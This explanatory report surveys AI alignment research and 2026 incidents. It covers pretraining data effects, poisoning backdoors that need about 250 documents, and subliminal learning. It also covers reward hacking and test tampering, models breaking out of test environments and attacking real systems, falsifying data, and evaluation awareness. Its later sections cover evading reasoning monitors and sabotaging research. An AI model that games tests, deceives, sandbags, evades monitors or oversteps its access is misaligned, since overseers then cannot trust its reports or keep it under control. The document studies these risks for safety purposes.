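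Tice and colleagues compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, varying only the training text about AI. The first trained on ordinary web text. The second trained on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The third and fourth trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI behaves badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

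The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them bad. The bad action typically helped the AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or deceive its developers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, covered situations (%) | Bad choices, other situations (%) |
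|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the benefit carried over to new situations and lasted through later training. After all the models had received the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the fourth model chose badly 9% of the time and the first 34%. Adding the stories only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. The method lowered scores on seven tests of ability by an average of between 2 and 4 percentage points.

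The models were too weak to carry out a long task, so this experiment measured which option they would pick rather than what they would do. All the questions came from writing about AI safety and had the same two-option form, so a model could do well by learning what an AI in a story about AI safety is supposed to say. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per model, though differences as large as 45% against 9% are unlikely to be due to chance.

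Contrary to what a developer would expect, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose badly less often after fine-tuning than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary findings in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat, without any examples of cheating, could make it cheat either more or less. A developer who knows exactly what a document says may therefore still have to train a model on it to find out how it affects the model's behaviour.

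### Poisoned documents

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to get a document into a developer's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison.

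Researchers pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

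As developers collect more text, an attacker has more places to plant poisoned documents and does not need to plant more of them. Filtering makes poisoning harder, but if an attacker planted 25,000 documents, a filter that catches 99% of them would still let 250 through.

Gibberish output does little harm, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing chatbot to obey harmful requests containing the trigger. In one experiment, the backdoors faded as the researchers continued training on clean text, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. The largest models they pretrained were far smaller than today's leading models, so the number of poisoned examples needed may not stay constant at that scale.

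A developer can change a model's behavior through training data much more broadly than an attacker can. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AI and used them to shift the model's choices across a wide range of situations. The 250 poisoned documents produced only one behavior, in response to one phrase, though that may be all the attacker needs.

### Lessons that the data does not appear to contain

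A poisoned document at least looks odd to anyone who reads it. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case where reading the data would not help, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete any answer that contains something other than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. After this training, the student is more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

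Researchers do not agree on how this happens, but a simplified example shows how it could. Suppose one weight affects both how often a model writes the number 7 and how much it favours cats. Telling the teacher to love cats makes it write 7 slightly more often. Training the student to produce the same numbers raises that weight, which also makes the student favour cats more.

In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student model's chance of mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training examples, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect also depended on LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. For a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, a typical addition has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect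 disappeared, and they concluded that it was a fragile side effect of the shortcut.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports conflicting results. Its experiments found subliminal learning without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, sizes and designs, which earlier results had suggested was impossible. The experiments used models that had only been pretrained, whereas Nief and colleagues used finished chatbots, so both findings may be right for the models tested.

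*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misalignment passed from teacher to student the same way a harmless fondness for wolves does. Filters may not stop it, because *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a bias still reaches the student after fixed rules and a language model judge have removed every answer that mentions the subject of the bias. Developers who train models on text written by other models therefore need to know what the text says, which model wrote it, and what state that model was in.

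In emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a visible fault in the training data has much broader effects than the fault suggests. Someone reviewing the insecure code used in *Conditional misalignment* might reasonably have expected the model to write bad code, but not to give misaligned answers on other subjects.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training makes models misaligned on some questions much more than on others. They could partly predict which questions from the activations those questions produced before the training. A developer might eventually use such predictions as a warning, though it would have to know which questions to ask. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI, but failed.

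### Rewards as training data

In reinforcement learning, the developer has to control what earns a reward instead of what the model reads. This is hard because the scoring program can measure only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Anthropic gives the example of an AI that learned a boat-racing game that gave points at checkpoints. The AI never finished the race, because it could score more by circling the checkpoints forever. Researchers call this reward hacking.

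Suppose a model earns one point whenever its program passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time, while a trick that alters the tests always passes. The model starts by using the trick in 1% of its attempts, so a developer who reads 20 of them has an 82% chance of not seeing it. Now suppose each round of training multiplies the probability of each approach by its average reward, then rescales the two so that they add up to 100%. The trick's share rises to 3% after one round, 10% after two, 27% after three, 55% after four and 93% after six. Real training takes smaller steps, but it also makes the trick more common.

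*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, reports that current AI agents often write programs that pass the tests without solving the problem, or tamper with the tests themselves. They sometimes do so after noting that their instructions forbid it. MIRI also cites a finding that models openly justified the hack in their written reasoning in 72% of cases. Developers could therefore catch many hacks by reading that reasoning, but punishing a model for what it writes there could teach it to hide its intentions.

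Learning to hack rewards can make a model misbehave in other ways, as training on insecure code does. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and went on to deceive people and sabotage work. Strictly forbidding the cheating made the deception and sabotage worse. A plausible reason is that a model that earns rewards by breaking an explicit rule learns that breaking rules works. Some developers now instead tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, a method called inoculation prompting. Tice and colleagues count it among the best available defences against emergent misalignment.

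Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to keep bad rewards out of a large training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed the model, then in training, writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code. The model was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training environments and resumed training.

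By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally scored some models on their written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some of the environments with problems had stayed in use too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

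In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests, after someone mistakenly left an internet connection open. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect and block attempts to escape from them. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused some of its work over safety concerns.

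Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the break-ins. To test this, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large model on 80 real environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never attempted an unauthorized attack. This is good evidence that rewards for cheating can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they contributed to the real incidents, because Anthropic had removed many of the flawed environments from its normal training, and its released models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations.

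The experimental model also looked aligned in tests with no obvious scorer, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem. In a later report on the July incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test that gives the model a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether the model stops or looks for a way to cheat.

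## Whether the advantages shrink as models become more capable

Almost all the evidence so far concerns models whose work people can still check. Belrose and Pope expect developers to keep their advantages well beyond that stage, because earlier models will help oversee later ones. Their critics doubt that developers will be able to trust this help when they need it most.

### The generational argument

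*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes Belrose and Pope's view that this help from earlier models "can continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability".

The argument that developers can keep control of more capable models works like a mathematical induction. People must be able to control the first generation unaided, and control of each generation must make it possible to control the next. Suppose a developer trusts model 5 and is training model 6. Model 5 can check far more of model 6's answers than people could. Model 6 is also less capable than model 5 for most of its training, so the developer has time to correct its values before it becomes the more capable model. Model 6 then helps to train model 7.

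Pope also argued, in a reply to Soares in the comments under *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, that human values are easy for a model to learn and to use in its decisions. He said that developers would get an aligned AI before one that could destroy civilization by itself, on any natural path to greater capability.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Byrnes's post that the argument depends on what "control" means. He accepts that the process can continue if each generation can make sure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. But developers might manage only to monitor and audit each new model closely enough to prevent a catastrophe while using it to speed up their work, without knowing whether it shares their aims.

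Greenblatt's counterexample is a world in which every AI smarter than people secretly has other aims, and cooperates until somebody gives it work that people can hardly check. In that world, model 5 has behaved well because people would have noticed if it hadn't. The safeguards that contained it did not make it honest, so it can lie when its developers ask whether model 6 is safe, a question they can't answer themselves. Marks agreed, and added that Belrose and Pope could not justify a risk below 1% without a concrete proposal for passing alignment from one generation to the next.

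Even strong alignment might not survive every handover. If each handover independently succeeds with probability s, all k succeed with probability sᵏ. When s is 99%, the chance is 90% for ten handovers and 61% for fifty. When s is 95%, it is 60% for ten. The chance is higher if developers notice and repair failures, and lower if the handovers get harder.

Whether more capable models become harder to check depends partly on how people measure capability. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Suppose each generation doubles the horizon, from one hour to two, four and eight. The gap between neighbouring generations grows from one hour to four, but the newer model's horizon is always twice the older one's. If somebody can split a two-hour task into two one-hour parts,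 the model with a one-hour horizon will complete both parts about a quarter of the time, so the older model is never far behind. But checking a more capable model may not split up so neatly. Every step of a research plan can look sensible while the plan as a whole serves another purpose.

A misaligned model also needs much less ability to break this chain than to seize power. It only has to help train a successor that shares its aims, and can leave seizing power to that successor.

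*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that only a superhuman system could safely design and oversee another superhuman system. On this view, today's successes are weak evidence for Belrose and Pope's position, because pessimists also expected that weaker systems could oversee one another. Commenters replied that reviewing research often takes less time than producing it, and that a system able only to prove theorems could solve parts of the problem without being dangerous. The essay's author doubted that such a narrow system could help with the hardest parts.

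Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that models of roughly human ability could do a great deal of safety research. But he warned that preparing for models one step smarter than people might take as much work as 300 of the best researchers could do in 500 years. That is 150,000 years of work, which 15,000 copies of a model could finish in one year if each worked ten times as fast as a person and none had to wait for another's results. Vladimir Nesov objected that other copies would be speeding up the development of dangerous systems at the same time, so faster work on both would not obviously help safety research finish first. Greenblatt answered that safety might need less work than building an uncontrollable AI, but neither of them had evidence about which task is larger.

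### Dangers that may give no warning

Marks feared that deception might appear suddenly as models improve. Suppose an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.7, while a deceptive one earns 1 if it fools the human rater and 0 if it doesn't. Deception then earns more on average only if it works more than 70% of the time. Training therefore favors honesty in a model that would fool the rater 60% of the time, but deception in one that would do so 75% of the time. A developer could see deception become rarer over several generations of models and wrongly expect the trend to continue.

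People usually improve a scientific theory by testing it and learning from its failures. Soares argues that they may not survive to correct a wrong theory about what an AI will do when it first has a real chance to subvert humanity. Developers can simulate such a chance, but Soares expects a capable AI to find ways to tell that it isn't real. Human ratings can't help either, because raters could only penalize an AI for destroying the world after it had done so, which would be too late.

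Optimists reply that capability has grown gradually, so misaligned models should cause smaller disasters first, and developers can learn from those. This is a good argument about models that are reckless or bad at hiding their aims, but it is much weaker for a model that waits to act on its aims, because that model would cause no small disasters to learn from.

Byrnes's objection about models that keep learning on the job applied to more than testing. When a person thinks about a hard scientific question for ten minutes, they spend the last five building on what they worked out in the first five, and the thinking permanently changes their brain. Today's language models don't work this way, so Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to disavow their essay if the most powerful future systems turn out to learn in a meaningfully different way from today's models.

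Belrose refused, saying that her argument requires only that developers can optimize a system from the inside, whether or not it is a language model. She agreed that learning on the job is less stable, but pointed out that instability would hurt a model's abilities too. Byrnes would need to show that it hurts alignment much more, and in ways that developers would miss during training and testing.

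Several advantages could still weaken at once if models learn on the job. If 10,000 copies of a model each spent a month learning from a different customer, the developer would have 10,000 different models to test, each trained partly on customer files the developer had not chosen. Customers might resist rolling the copies back, since that would erase a month of learning. The developer could limit the damage by resetting the copies regularly, but they would lose some of what made them useful.

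### How evaluation awareness weakens a clean test

A model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness." A cipher can't change its behavior when a cryptanalyst tests it, because it does the same thing for everyone given the same key and message.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. Suppose also that aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass with probability q. If the model passes, the probability that it is misaligned becomes

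0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9).

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

An example with 1,000 models, 100 of them misaligned, shows where these figures come from. All 900 aligned models pass. If 5% of the misaligned models also pass, 5 of the 905 models that pass are misaligned. If all the misaligned models pass, the figure is 100 in 1,000, the same as before the test, so the developer has learned nothing from it.

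Running more tests of the same kind may not help. If a misaligned model had an independent 50% chance of passing each test, ten passes would cut a 10% risk of misalignment to about 0.01%. But if half of all misaligned models recognized every such test and passed it, while the others passed each one half the time, the risk after ten passes would still be 5.3%. The rule of three would also fail in this case, because the trials would not be independent.

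Evaluation awareness can also make a failed test harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. If aligned models never failed, one failure would prove misalignment. But if aligned models fail 20% of the time because of this mistake and misaligned models fail 50% of the time, a failure raises an initial 10% probability of misalignment to only 22%.

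### How often models recognize tests

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In the anti-scheming study that OpenAI and Apollo Research published in September 2025, this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites the study as evidence that models act innocent to pass tests they would otherwise fail.

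The rate was higher still in some tests of GPT-6 Astra. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

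Models are less likely to suspect a test when it is more realistic. OpenAI replayed real programming tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the computer systems' replies. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. When OpenAI gave Sol pairs of real conversations and Astra's simulated versions and asked which was real, Sol chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

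These rates allow a rough estimate of how much a clean test lowers the risk of misalignment. Suppose that misaligned models always pass when they recognize a test and pass 5% of the time when they don't. At a recognition rate of 9.6%, a clean test lowers a 10% risk to 1.5%. At 50.6%, it lowers the risk only to 5.6%. The calculation assumes that every misaligned model that recognizes a test uses that knowledge to pass, which may be too pessimistic. It also assumes that models always mention when they recognize a test, which is probably too optimistic.

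Anthropic's models show a broadly similar trend. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 also mentions them more often than Opus 4.7, although one automated audit found the opposite. Anthropic thinks that audit is wrong.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models recognize a test without saying so. They studied six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion weights. They made a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They applied the probe to real conversations and to questions from standard tests. Given one of each, the probe at the best layer told them apart more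 than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But test questions look different from ordinary conversation, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

The models rarely mentioned this distinction. Another AI system judged their answers to 1,000 test questions and found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's score for a question also barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. A developer who checks only what models write could therefore miss many cases in which they recognized a test.

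Heidari and colleagues found the distinction even in models that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuning made it clearer. In one model, the share of answers with some sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 6.1% in the final version. Models may thus become better at recognizing tests without anyone training them to.

### Attempts to suppress awareness

With access to the weights, developers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how it behaves without it. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become increasingly aware of tests during post-training. Anthropic steered the model's activations using features from a sparse autoencoder and pairs of statements such as "this scenario is real" and "this scenario is fiction". Afterwards the model mentioned tests less often.

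A later experiment made Claude Opus 4.6 cooperate somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions but changed its other behaviour little, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic therefore thought the model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than its tests suggested. It also offered a more reassuring explanation, that noticing a request looks staged may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. The model could do the same with a real criminal.

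*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, describes the same pattern in the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Steering the model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated increased its cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

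These results are mildly encouraging, because a model that was only pretending to be aligned might have changed much more. They would be more convincing if steering reliably removed the model's awareness of being tested. On Opus 4.6, steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. Heidari and colleagues got more mentions of tests by steering towards "evaluation", but no consistent reduction by steering the other way, mainly because their models rarely mentioned tests even without steering.

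### Tests that run out or reach real systems

Some tests have become too easy to measure the newest models. In "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR (May 2026) warned that its measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A model that completes almost every task may be slightly or far more capable than those tasks can measure.

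METR could add longer tasks, but someone would have to measure how long they take people. Having three skilled people each attempt 50 tasks of 160 hours would take 24,000 hours, or 12 years of work for one person. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold in the year a team might need to prepare those tasks.

Some safety tests are also becoming less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, because recent models score almost perfectly on them. Such tests can no longer show which of two models is safer.

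Testing very capable models can also do damage, which testing a cipher does not. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be solving security exercises when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Claude break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month also happened during tests.

OpenAI has since isolated its training and tests more strictly, encrypted its saved copies of Astra, and begun monitoring every run in which Astra uses tools, so that staff can stop it. It also requires new models to pass an alignment test before its employees can use them. These precautions make testing more expensive. They may also make it less realistic, since the lack of internet access gives a model another clue that it is in a test.

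### Reasoning that reveals less

Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other models to search it for signs of trouble. This gives developers a closer view of an adversary's thinking than cipher designers had. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes an expert who said that reading this reasoning was one of the only ways to reconstruct the July attack on Hugging Face. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

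OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that detection also fell for monitors that could read the reasoning, actions and answers together.

Part of the explanation is that Astra needs to write less. AISI's tests suggest that, without written reasoning, it may be able to handle tasks about ten times as long as earlier models could. Astra also has more control over what it writes. In one test, it sometimes shortened its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned that a monitor was present, which occasionally let it escape detection. When OpenAI told it to underperform on tests without getting caught, it could evade monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance.

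Monitors can still catch many destructive acts, such as deleting a database, because they appear in the record of what the model did. But deliberate underperformance can look just like an honest failure unless the model's reasoning reveals it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its real reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that most of these findings come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it is inclined to do.

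OpenAI has not explained the change. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Astra also uses a "looped" design, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, letting a model do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI is quite confident that this did not cause the increase in control. The experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the design. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card, the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 is also somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

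This makes one of OpenAI's most encouraging results less certain. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 programming tasks, a monitor that relied on the models' written reasoning flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true totals would be about 91 and 85. These detection rates are hypothetical, and the real ones are needed to compare the two models. OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after removing the cases where either model mentioned a test, but that check also relied on written reasoning.

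### Models that do the defending

Models are also doing more of the work of building and checking their successors. Reuters reported in "Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models" (September 2026) that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work.

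A misaligned model could sabotage the research used to build new models, a risk that cipher designers never faced from old ciphers. Suppose a company runs 1,000 research projects, a misaligned model sabotages 5 of them, and staff thoroughly recheck a random tenth of all projects. The chance that they recheck none of the sabotaged ones is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The model might sabotage a project just by reversing a sign in the analysis, which it could do with hardly any written reasoning. The company would do better if it knew which projects mattered most and checked those first.

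Current tests show little sign that the advantages shrink as models become more capable. OpenAI reports that AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra never did so in 20,000 further runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. But after some of the falsifications, it repeated the false claim to a person or didn't disclose the error. Apollo's warning about evaluation awareness also applies to these results.

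### What improves with capability

MIRI argues that more capable models deceive more and game more tests, and cites an earlier Apollo study that found they scheme more often. Astra does not fit this pattern in most of OpenAI's tests. The table gives some of the results. OpenAI ran the first three tests with the models thinking as long as they could, and the workplace test without the usual instructions about asking for permission.

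| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5 | 0 |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked a forbidden system during a very hard security exercise | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8 | 3.4 |

OpenAI designed the forbidden-system test after the Hugging Face attack, and says it built no training tasks to imitate either one, although it does penalize cheating in general. If so, Astra had learned something that carried over to a new opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI also scored the first three tests on what the models did, so Astra could not improve its results just by revealing less in its reasoning. Evaluation awareness might still have improved them, since Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the security exercises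 were impossible on purpose.

AISI's supply-chain simulations, in which Astra did worse than Sol, suggest the opposite. But Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. A developer can use clear instructions to prevent the violations it foresees, but AISI's result suggests that Astra does not reliably infer unstated limits.

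Defences against misuse have improved too. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect prompt injections, which reach a model through a web page or document, succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Sol, an 18-fold reduction. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gave attackers 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Attackers will also get better models to help them, but the developer has each new model first and can train it against automated attackers before release.

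Automated repair and better tools for reading models also help, but mostly with known faults. Models that recognize tests or give uninformative reasoning hinder developers most in the search for unknown faults.

| Advantage | Effect of greater capability | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Developers get better reading tools and can steer a model during tests, but written reasoning reveals less and steering may leave unspoken awareness in place | Good that Astra's reasoning is less revealing; weak on whether other tools can make up for it |
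| Retraining | Known faults become cheaper to repair, but a misaligned model could pass its aims to its successor | Good for known faults; the danger to successors rests mainly on argument |
| Rollback | Developers can still switch hosted models quickly, but an agent can do more harm first, and learning on the job would make old versions less attractive | Good that agents can cause harm before release; speculative for models that keep learning |
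| Testing before release | Simulations become more realistic and models can run more of the tests, but models recognize tests more often, some tests run out, and others reach real systems | Good that models mention tests more often; mixed on how much this changes their behaviour |
| Control over the training data | Models can check more data than people can, but learning on the job would add data that the developer did not choose | Weak in both directions |
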